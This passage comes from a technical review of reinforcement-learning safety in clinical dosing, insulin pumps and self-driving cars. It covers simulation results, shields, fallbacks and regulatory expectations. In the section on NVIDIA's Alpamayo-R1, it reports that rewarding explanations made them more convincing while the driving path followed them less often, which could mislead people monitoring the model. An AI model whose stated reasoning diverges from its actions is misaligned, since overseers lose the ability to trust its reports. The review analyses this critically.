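| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 mL an hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

The AI's advice clearly changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation made almost no difference. Doctors who said the explanations were useful did not follow the advice more closely. The explanation was a basic list of the five measurements that best matched the patient's cluster, and some doctors found it medically implausible. The study did not assess whether the changed doses were better or worse.

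### Mistakes that doctors and the algorithm share

A doctor can only stop a mistake that they recognise. The AI Clinician learned from doctors' decisions, and the doctors in its training data left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. If the AI Clinician also recommends leaving it untreated, the doctor reviewing the recommendation may well agree. The simulation did not test this, because most specialists would reject the unsafe doses it used.

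Even if doctors catch most hazardous recommendations, some risk remains over a long stay. If 1.9% of recommendations are hazardous, as with the retrained policy, and doctors let 17% of those through, about 13% of patients would receive at least one hazardous dose in a week of 42 decisions. This is a rough estimate because it treats decisions as independent and combines two studies that define a hazardous dose differently.

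Doctors can also improve on poor advice without rejecting it outright. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their AI recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among similar past patients, without using RL. On past records, its policy scored better than doctors overall, but the advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal results.

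The physicians treated written cases chosen for their difficulty, and a panel of five experts had already rated every option. Without advice, the physicians chose one of the best treatments 47% of the time. With a single recommendation, they did so 56% of the time, although the recommended treatment was one of the best in only 32% of cases. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment close to it that was often better.

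The improvement over unaided physicians could have been due to chance. The physicians were also more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, by about the same amount whether the advice was good or bad.

Warnings did not work better than recommendations. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid and chose one of the best treatments 43% of the time. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments less often than they would have without advice. A safety feature that flags dangerous doses can therefore cause harm if its warnings are wrong.

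### How little evidence comes from patients

No patient in these studies received a different dose because of an algorithm's advice. The 2018 paper and the hazard study were retrospective, and the studies of doctors used a mannequin or written cases. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues reported that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way.

The OVISS study, published in JAMA in 2025, used RL to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure. Sivaraman and colleagues list its model and the AI Clinician among those whose advice researchers have evaluated retrospectively, without involving clinicians.

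Good retrospective results may not carry over to clinical use. In an example from the simulation paper, an alert for acute kidney injury performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

Researchers have also applied RL to mechanical ventilation, for example to decide when a patient can come off the ventilator. Choosing ventilator settings is difficult because the same setting can help one patient and harm another. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of this syndrome, a severe lung failure, one with much stronger inflammation than the other. High pressure at the end of each breath harmed patients with strong inflammation but may have helped the rest.

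A policy without information on which type a patient has could recommend a pressure that works on average but injures the more inflamed group, whose mortality is already about twice as high. Models can now identify the type from routine hospital data, so developers could include it in the policy's state. The doctor would also need to know the type, because otherwise a harmful pressure setting could look ordinary.

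## What happens when the algorithm treats the patient directly?

When no doctor approves each dose, the device needs built-in limits and fallbacks to protect the patient, because the learned policy can choose the wrong dose for a patient it has never treated. In a simulated test of diabetes care, seven of eight safe RL algorithms met clinical targets on the patients they trained on but missed those targets on new patients. A shield that forecast each patient's glucose improved the results, but its guarantee holds only if the forecasts are accurate enough, and for many patients they were not.

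### How automated insulin delivery works

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost none, while people with type 2 respond weakly to it and may also produce too little. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes, a control algorithm that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers it under the skin. The pump provides a slow background supply (*basal* insulin) and larger single doses (*boluses*) to cover meals or correct high glucose.

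The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Glucose above this range does most of its damage over years, but glucose below it, called hypoglycaemia, can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within the hour.

Fast-acting insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. If a dose is too large, the pump can stop adding insulin, but it cannot remove what is already in the body. The person has to eat sugar, or someone has to give them glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

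The delay also makes it easy to give the same correction twice. Suppose a person's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, and a controller gives 1.4 units to bring it from 180 to 110. An hour later the sensor reads 165. A controller that ignores the first dose would give another 1.1 units, and glucose would end up at 55. A better controller keeps track of *insulin on board*, the part of earlier doses that has not yet acted. Here that is 1.1 units, the amount still needed, so the correct new dose is zero.

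### The same dose in two patients

Keeping track of earlier doses does not help if the controller is wrong about how strongly a patient responds. The dose of 1.4 units brings the first person to

180 − 1.4 × 50 = 110 mg/dL

In a second person, whose glucose falls by 80 per unit, it leads to

180 − 1.4 × 80 = 68 mg/dL

This is just below the limit of 70. Both people had the same sensor reading, so a policy that learned only from the first would give the second the same dose.

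A cautious controller could give half the dose and wait. Glucose would settle at 145 in the first person and 124 in the second, and the controller could work out each person's sensitivity from how far it dropped. But the first person would spend hours longer above the target. Meals, exercise and illness also change glucose, so a single drop is weak evidence of sensitivity.

### Eight safe algorithms on unfamiliar patients

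In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested how a policy performs on patients who respond differently from those it was trained on. They used 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) in three versions: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one.

Every five minutes, the policy could recommend a bolus, a meal or both, while basal insulin stayed fixed. It received 14 measurements, including a noisy glucose reading, the bolus insulin still active, and the time and size of the next planned meal, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity. The virtual patients followed every recommendation that the simulator's rules allowed, so the policy's mistakes affected them directly.

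All eight algorithms are designed to keep average cost below a limit, either by adjusting the penalty weight on cost, as PPO-Lagrangian does, or by restricting each update, as CPO does. Each mg/dL of low glucose (below 70) adds 7.5 times as much cost as each mg/dL of high glucose (above 180), and the rate is higher still below 54 and above 250.

Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single patient for five million steps, equal to about 48 years of treatment. They then tested it for seven simulated days on the other nine patients in the same age group, without further training. They repeated this with three random seeds for every combination of algorithm, diabetes type and age group.

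They measured time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180, and a risk index based on each glucose value G:

risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

A glucose of 110 scores almost 0, 180 scores about 8, and 54 scores about 18. The table gives averages over all diabetes types and age groups.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training → new |
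|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −11 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −12 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −13 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

The targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none met either on the new patients. A drop of ten percentage points in time in range means 2.4 more hours a day outside the range. PCPO had already failed in training, so its result is weak evidence about new patients.

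Most of the errors were towards low glucose, the more dangerous direction. For type 1 patients treated by CPO, the rate of hypoglycaemic events was 12.4%, compared with 0.3% for high glucose, even though the simulator blocked any bolus when glucose was below 70, within an hour of the previous bolus, or after eight boluses in a day. A rule based on the current reading cannot block a dose given at 180 that lowers glucose to 68 two hours later.

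The algorithms' theorems cover average cost in the training environment, not clinical targets in other patients, so these results do not contradict them. Some of the loss may have occurred because the new patients were harder to treat. Kwon and colleagues did not train policies on those patients, so the experiment cannot separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Training on one patient is an extreme test. A developer with a simulator could train on hundreds of varied patients, which would probably narrow the gap.

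### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the trained policies. Its response depends on the current glucose reading.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Strongly favours eating carbohydrate, typically 15 g, and discourages every bolus |
| 60 to 80 | Makes no forecasts and mostly leaves the choice to the policy |
| 80 or above | Forecasts glucose for the policy's preferred boluses, each combined with every meal size, and penalises any combination that would take it below 80 or above an upper limit |

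Between 70 and 180, it also discourages larger boluses. It makes no forecasts between 60 and 80 because small errors there had caused it to recommend carbohydrate repeatedly.

A neural network forecasts several possible glucose curves for the next two hours, and the shield combines them using the weights that best fit the patient's recent data. If the second person's record showed glucose falling by 80 per unit, the forecast for 1.4 units would reach 68, and the shield would penalise the dose. For someone without enough history, the shield has only its fixed rules.

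The penalty makes an unsafe action less likely but does not forbid it. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous bolus a probability of 99% and a safe one 1%. A penalty of 5 would lower the probability of the dangerous bolus to 40%, and a penalty of 15 would lower it to about 0.003%.

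The shield raised time in range for both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in all three settings, but the often-quoted gains of 13 to 14 percentage points apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian with shield | CPO with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | 85.6% (+8.1 points) | 85.5% (+4.7) |
| Type 2 with pump | 93.0% (+14.2) | 95.1% (+13.5) |
| Type 2 without pump | 81.8% (+4.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |

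The shield intervened in 28% to 29% of decisions for these two algorithms, so it provided much of the control. The shield could not help PCPO much because it mostly selects among actions the policy already favours.

Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on the low-glucose suspension in commercial pumps. For type 1 patients treated by CPO, the fixed rules cut hypoglycaemic events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the forecasting shield cut them only to 5.5%. But the fixed rules also raised high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, and the overall risk index got worse. Kwon and colleagues regard this as a failure of fixed rules, though a parent worried about a child's glucose falling overnight might still prefer them.

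The comparison may also understate how well real pumps perform. The rule-based shield forced a correction bolus when glucose was very high and little insulin from earlier doses was still active, and these boluses contributed to large glucose swings. The shield also could not reduce basal insulin, one of the main ways a real automated system prevents hypoglycaemia.

### When the forecast is wrong

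The shield comes with a theorem. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε during the next two hours. If the shield permits only actions with a forecast of at least 70 + ε, then

true glucose ≥ forecast − ε ≥ 70

with the same probability. The shield's limit of 80 therefore allows for an error of 10 mg/dL.

Kwon and colleagues chose this margin because it was about twice the root-mean-square forecasting error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main test. But in a separate test on unseen data, the average error was about 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. It exceeded 10 in five of the nine combinations of diabetes type and age group. Fitting the forecast to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

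These averages include forecasts that were too low, which don't raise the risk of hypoglycaemia. They are also taken over time, while the theorem requires a bound on the largest overestimate at any point in the two hours. Even so, a margin of 10 is unconvincing when the average error is 30. If the shield used a fall of 50 per unit for the second person, it would forecast 110 and allow the dose that leads to 68, an error of 42.

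The guarantee also covers only the actions that the shield checks, and only for two hours, although insulin can act for longer.

All this evidence comes from simulated patients who announced their planned meals and never ignored a recommendation. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could invalidate the forecasts.

### What regulators expect from a closed-loop device

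The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. These include automatic insulin delivery and systems that adjust blood-pressure drugs, like the hypothetical dosing controller. The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for such controllers, or an equivalent method.

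The standard defines a *fallback mode* as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it detects a fault. If a sensor disconnects, for example, the device can alert the user and continue treatment at a preset rate, which for an insulin pump could be the patient's usual basal rate. Stopping insulin would be dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes, so a safe fallback has to keep supplying some.

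FDA also recommends that the device display why it switched modes and how much drug it has delivered. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. If the first person injected 1.4 units by hand while the sensor was off, and the controller then repeated the correction, glucose would fall from 180 to 40.

Other recommended protections include:

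- **Dose limits.** These can cover each dose, how quickly it changes and the total over time, including drug that the body has not yet responded to.
- **Entry conditions.** Automatic control should start only when the algorithm has enough information about the patient.
- **Warnings.** The device should alert the user when it is close to its limits, for example if it has been delivering the maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.
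- **Records.** A log of doses, mode changes and user actions lets investigators find the cause of a failure.

Manufacturers should also test whether users can respond in time when a fallback depends on them. This is a serious concern with insulin because the user may be asleep or already confused by low glucose. FDA also warns that successful control can hide a worsening condition. If an infection keeps raising a patient's insulin needs, the device may hold glucose steady, so the usual alarm doesn't sound.

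A fallback for detected faults does not cover a device that works correctly but has a wrong model of the patient. The second person's sensor is accurate, the pump delivers exactly 1.4 units, and the software runs as designed.

FDA expects manufacturers to account for differences between patients, test worst-case conditions and design devices to detect unsafe situations. Its guidance has no specific recommendations on machine learning, but the agency advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with it. They should describe how the patients used to develop and test a learned controller represent those who will use it, which would be hard to do for a policy trained on one child.

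*SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes a fallback for digital therapies, such as apps that treat depression. If confidence in a prediction falls below a set threshold, even if nothing has failed, the system switches to the lowest-risk treatment that clinicians have validated and flags the patient for review. This would answer the last two questions from the start of the report, provided the confidence estimate is reliable. Rim found no safety violations in a test on 100 virtual patients with depression, but also designed the patients and the safety thresholds.

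Changing a learned controller after approval raises a further problem, because the evidence covers only the version the manufacturer tested. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. Since late 2022, the law has also let manufacturers seek advance authorisation for specified changes through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes what may change and how the manufacturer will test it. For example, a plan could allow retraining on new data if the new policy passes the same tests as the old one. Online learning that changes the dosing policy after every patient would be much harder to fit into such a plan.

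### RL insulin dosing in people

Well-known commercial insulin systems use methods from control engineering. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses a form of PID control, and Insulet's Omnipod 5 uses model predictive control. Both methods let engineers set explicit limits on insulin delivery and analyse how the controller responds to a given reading.

RL insulin dosing has reached patients in at least one small trial. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, a model-based system for choosing insulin doses. Its developers tested it in stages, from simulation to hospital patients, and then in a trial with 16 people. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

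The trial had no comparison group, so changes in diet or closer medical attention could explain part of the improvement. Sixteen patients are also too few to show that severe hypoglycaemia is rare. Even if each patient had a 17% risk, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. If a doctor could veto the doses, the absence of severe cases would also partly reflect the doctor's judgement.

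In earlier tests on hospital patients, RL-DITR had an average dosing error of 1.18 units and outperformed junior and intermediate-level doctors. An error of that size would change glucose by 59 mg/dL in the first person from the example and 94 mg/dL in the second. People with type 2 diabetes usually respond less to each unit, so the same error would tend to matter less for them.

Researchers continue to develop RL systems for type 1 diabetes, where the margin for error is smaller. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) set out to build a system that uses DQN to recommend insulin doses from continuous glucose readings. Any dose limits and fallback would have to come from outside the DQN algorithm.

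### An algorithm that can learn safely from patients

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Oralytics, a dental-health system whose algorithm learned online from people during a registered clinical trial. The algorithm decided only whether to send each participant a phone message encouraging them to look after their teeth. It made this decision twice a day, shortly before their usual brushing times. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each of whom took part for 70 days.

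The algorithm used *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible estimates of how much a message will help. The more of those estimates show a benefit, the more likely the algorithm is to send a message. It therefore explores when it is uncertain and chooses more consistently as evidence accumulates. Every Sunday it updated its estimates using data from all participants, because 140 decisions per person were too few to learn from separately.

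Exploration is acceptable here because a bad choice means an annoying message or a missed reminder. The designers still planned for three kinds of failure:

1. If a participant's phone could not get the latest message schedule, it used the last one it had received. The system calculated a schedule for the next 70 days every morning, so an old one would still cover the current day.
2. If the system could not create a schedule, it decided at random, with a 50% chance of sending each message.
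3. If data were missing or malformed, the system stored what it had but did not learn from it.

These fallbacks kept the trial running as registered, without improvised changes that would make it hard for other scientists to replicate. But they did not prevent an engineering fault that caused the system to save data incorrectly for seven participants, whom Trella and colleagues had to leave out of their analysis.

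An insulin pump could safely copy only the third fallback, refusing to learn from bad data. An old schedule of boluses would ignore what the patient had eaten since, and a random choice would give 1.4 units half the time, regardless of the patient's glucose level. Even the third fallback would not be enough, because the pump would still have to decide how much insulin to deliver while the sensor was unreliable.

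## How safe are driving policies trained by reinforcement learning?

In simulation, the best driving policies trained by reinforcement learning (RL) cause few avoidable collisions, and adding RL to a policy trained to imitate human drivers can make it fail less often in difficult situations. None of the main published experiments shows how often such a policy would kill someone on a real road. Measuring that rate would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and simulators leave out much of what makes roads dangerous.

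### Where RL enters a driving system

A conventional self-driving system has separate parts. Perception software locates other road users, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a *planner* chooses the car's path and speed. An *end-to-end* system replaces most of these parts with one neural network that turns camera images into a path. Developers have documented three main uses of RL in these systems:

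- **Training a planner from scratch.** The planner drives in a simulator and learns entirely from reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple.
- **Improving a planner that imitates people.** Human driving teaches the planner ordinary behaviour, and RL adds a penalty for crashing. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo.
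- **Fine-tuning a large model.** A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and outputs a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that went through a final stage of RL. Xiaomi's *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) applies RL to an end-to-end driving policy.

These papers describe research systems. The Apple policy drove only in simulation, while NVIDIA put its model in a test vehicle. Lu and colleagues do not claim that Waymo's robotaxis use their method.

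NVIDIA (2026) made stronger claims in a press release, which presented a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, as a reasoning model for robotaxis that would make "level 4" development safer. (A level 4 car drives itself under set conditions, with nobody ready to take over.) NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists more modest uses for the model, such as teaching smaller models that run in the car, labelling data and evaluating other systems. The press release also announced AlpaGym, software for training driving models with RL in a simulator. NVIDIA's guide explains how to install AlpaGym and define a reward, but gives no collision results.

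### Waymo's mix of imitation and RL

Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their algorithm, BC-SAC, adds an imitation term to SAC and maximises

expected return + λ E[ log π(a | s) ]

The second term, weighted by λ, is an average over the recorded human decisions. It rises when the policy gives a high probability to the action a that the human took in state s. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but the reward has more influence in rare ones because there are few human decisions to copy. The reward subtracts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge.

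In the simulator, every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A run failed if the car touched anything or left the road during the ten seconds. A separate model ranked the segments by how likely they were to lead to a collision or near miss, and the table shows results for policies trained on the riskiest 10%. MGAIL is an imitation algorithm that trains by driving in the simulator, while plain imitation only learns to predict the human's next action.

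| Algorithm | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC without imitation | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest segments, the result the paper emphasises, but it did no better across all segments. It also covered less distance, so some of its advantage may come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large increase in failures.

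A failure rate of 2.8% per ten seconds means one failure about every six minutes. That would be intolerable on a road, but not all of these failures were the policy's fault. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each algorithm by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, and six of MGAIL's, the policy departed from the recorded path and was hit by a replayed car that could not react. In another seven of BC-SAC's, the car strayed into the wrong lane or merged badly, which MGAIL never did in the sample. The reward did not cover traffic rules, so the policy could learn them only through imitation.

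Lu and colleagues call reinforcement learning "a fail-safe" for unfamiliar situations, but their system has no backup if the trained policy fails. They left both an explicit safety constraint and a rule-based fallback layer to future work.

### Apple's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy without human driving data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, so it learns by driving among copies of itself, a method called *self-play*. Each simulated world has up to 150 road users and is an altered version of one of eight maps, which have 136 km of road in total. Training used PPO and covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

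Collision penalties are hard to learn from when crashes are rare, and training at this scale provides more crashes. Even at the US rate of police-reported crashes, 1.6 billion km of driving would include about 1,900. The algorithm also spends less of its training on uneventful driving, because it discards up to 80% of its samples and keeps those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

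Each simulated driver has its own reward weights, which the policy receives as inputs. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. This variety prepares the policy for bad drivers, but it also means that, once trained, it can drive in any of these ways. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that lowering one of these inputs makes the policy more likely to run red lights. A developer who installed it in a car would have to make sure that the inputs could never change by accident.

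The researchers tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best previous result on each. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, build short scenarios from recorded traffic. The researchers reviewed every collision in those two and judged its cause.

| Cause of collision | nuPlan (1,118 scenarios) | Waymax (44,097 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty starting position or sensor noise | 9 | 78 |
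| Behaviour of other simulated road users | 6 | 104 |
| Avoidable error by the policy | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 187 |

The five avoidable collisions occurred in 44,097 scenarios, each covering less than 100 metres. That is under 4,410 km of driving in total, or at least one avoidable collision per 880 km. The scenarios include merges, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians, so they may be harder than average driving, and other factors contributed to some of the five collisions. The developers judged fault themselves. In two of the nuPlan collisions, another vehicle had run a red light, which a watchful human driver can sometimes anticipate.

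The study's best-known figure, an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, was measured in Gigaflow itself, under easier conditions than in training. The researchers reduced the random disturbances to the cars' motion, let the policy act more often, and set every road user to put safety first. The result therefore describes traffic in which all road users are careful copies of the same driving policy. The researchers compare it with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers, but also cite a rate of one per 24,800 km for San Francisco. These two human figures differ by a factor of 33, so the comparison depends heavily on the kind of driving and on which crashes are counted.

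The policy's value network detects some kinds of danger, giving low values to states in which the car is taking a corner too fast or is about to hit another vehicle. A developer could use these low values as an alarm, but the value network is not used to choose actions after training.

### More maps, fewer collisions

The 2026 study *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* suggests that self-play needs a variety of maps as well as distance driven. It varies the number of training maps, then tests the policies in traffic that follows a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

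| Training maps | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

A second test gave a similar pattern, with at-fault collisions falling from 46.2% to 4.9%. In both tests, the last increase, from 10,000 maps to 50,000, did not reduce at-fault collisions any further. These are among the clearest closed-loop results of 2026, and the best policies still caused collisions in 3% to 5% of cases. ("Closed-loop" means that the policy's own actions determine where the car goes next.)

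*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that human driving data reduced at-fault collisions when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, 30 minutes of human driving cut the collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Three hours cut it only to 21.8%, so more human data did not always make the policy safer.

### What RL added to NVIDIA's model

Alpamayo-R1 learned in stages. It first learned to predict paths from recorded driving, then to explain its decisions by imitating 700,000 labelled examples. The RL stage used a form of GRPO with three rewards:

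1. A separate AI model scored the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation.
2. A rule gave one point if the path matched the explanation, and none if it did not or if the explanation was unclear.
3. A path reward penalised collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

NVIDIA tested these on a version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest version. It scored the model's predicted paths on recorded scenes instead of letting the model drive.

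| Training | Explanation score | Path matches explanation | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| RL, explanation reward | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| RL, explanation and matching rewards | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| RL, all rewards | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Training with all three rewards nearly halved close encounters. As the second row shows, rewarding good explanations made them more convincing, but the car's path followed them less often. The explanations could therefore mislead anyone using them to monitor the model. Even with all three rewards, about one path in six did not match its explanation or had an explanation too unclear to check.

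The abstract reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation, but these figures compare models trained with and without explanations, before any RL. The test had 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, so the fall in close encounters from 4% to 3% amounts to about one scenario, well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA counted only close encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between failures hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km.

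That simulator also replayed recorded traffic. NVIDIA excluded events that occurred after the car had moved more than four metres from its recorded path, to avoid errors caused by poor image quality. This is a reasonable way to handle the image problem, but it could also exclude some of the worst driving.

NVIDIA reports that a vehicle using the model drove through complex city streets without human intervention, and concludes that the improvements in simulation carry over to real driving. The paper doesn't give the distance driven or compare the model with an earlier one, so the test shows only that the system can run in a car.

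### How simulated traffic can mislead

Replayed road users don't react to the policy being tested, so they can make it look worse than it is, for example by driving into its car when it slows down. They can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose a human driver in the recording signalled before changing lanes, and the car behind slowed to make room. If a learned policy makes the same lane change without signalling, the replayed car will still slow down, and the simulator will record a safe manoeuvre.

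Formulas such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) let the other cars in a simulation react, usually by adjusting their speed to the gap in front. But they don't reproduce human errors such as distraction by a phone or misjudging a junction unless someone adds them. Simulated drivers can also be unrealistically bad, and the Waymax cars sometimes swerved straight into the car driven by the Apple policy.

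In self-play, a driving policy trains with copies of itself. The copies might learn that whichever car reaches a narrow gap second always gives way. A human driver who expects the larger vehicle to give way would not follow this convention. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies differences from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on roads, because such policies may not coordinate safely with people.

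Training improves when the surrounding traffic reacts more realistically to the car. *PerlAD* (2026), which uses RL to control a car's speed, reports better closed-loop driving as the share of reactive traffic in training increases. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), training with reactive traffic instead of fixed recordings reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on one dataset and 79.5% on a denser one. If reactions matter this much in training, a test without them can miss a serious weakness.

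Some developers now train the simulator on data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports substantially fewer collisions after RL in a learned *world model*, which predicts how a traffic scene will develop. Xiaomi tested the policy on scenes it had not used for training, but these tests were also in simulation, so they would not reveal any error that the training and test simulators share. For example, if both let cars stop too quickly on wet roads, the policy could learn to brake too late and still pass.

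Sensor faults are another gap. Apple's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, with random noise added and some road users hidden. It coped with the errors in nuPlan and Waymax, which include wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. That is useful evidence of robustness, but the policy never receives camera images, so these tests don't cover faults such as low sun blinding a camera. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres for every second its sensors miss a pedestrian. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely leaves out perception and that they cannot yet make claims about physical roads.

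### How many miles would prove that deaths are rare?

Driving on real roads avoids these problems, but fatal crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to measure them. Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%. That requires

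rn ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, so n ≥ 3/r

The *rule of three* gives the distance a driving policy must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below a given limit. For a limit of one death per 100 million miles, that distance is 300 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need six years to cover it. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 474 million miles.

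A car that is only just safe enough would also probably miss the target. If its true rate were exactly one death per 100 million miles, it would have a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

Ordinary crashes are much easier to measure. The US has about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km of driving, so by the rule of three, a policy would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash to show that its rate is no higher. The same fleet could drive that in about 11 days. But a low rate of minor crashes does not prove a low rate of deaths, since a policy might avoid scrapes in car parks and still fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

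The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later, so tests on dry Californian streets are weak evidence of safety in snow. It also assumes that the policy stays the same. If developers retrain it every month, the miles driven by older versions are evidence of the new version's safety only to the extent that the versions behave alike, which the developers would have to show separately.

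At its training speed, the Gigaflow simulator could cover 300 million miles in about 67 hours, for less than $2,500 in computing costs. If no deaths occurred over that distance, the rule of three would give a valid upper bound on the death rate in the simulation. Applying that bound to real roads would require evidence that the simulator reproduces fatal situations about as often as they occur there.

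### A learned policy with a baseline driver

Most of these policies have no fallback of their own. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) present an exception in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. Their method keeps a baseline driver in control unless the learned policy is confidently better. They call the result "guaranteed continuous improvement", meaning that more training never makes performance worse.

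The idea developed from *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), in which a rule-based policy normally drives and RL intervenes only when the rules seem to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. This allowed the car to benefit from a policy that had not finished training. Two of the same researchers also worked on *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023), which seeks to identify unreliable RL decisions and protect the car from them.

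Unlike standard algorithms, the 2023 method estimates whether its learned policy is reliable while the car is driving, and it uses a fallback when the policy is not. It resembles SPIBB, which copies doctors' choices where records are scarce. It compares how well the learned policy and the fallback are likely to perform, whereas a shield checks whether an action is safe.

The protection this guarantee offers depends first on the baseline because, as with SPIBB, a poor baseline allows poor results. If the baseline were Autoware.Universe, which crashed once every 535 km in tests by Liu and colleagues, a system that crashed just as often would satisfy the guarantee. In an unfamiliar situation that neither the learned policy nor the baseline can handle, the baseline takes over and may crash.

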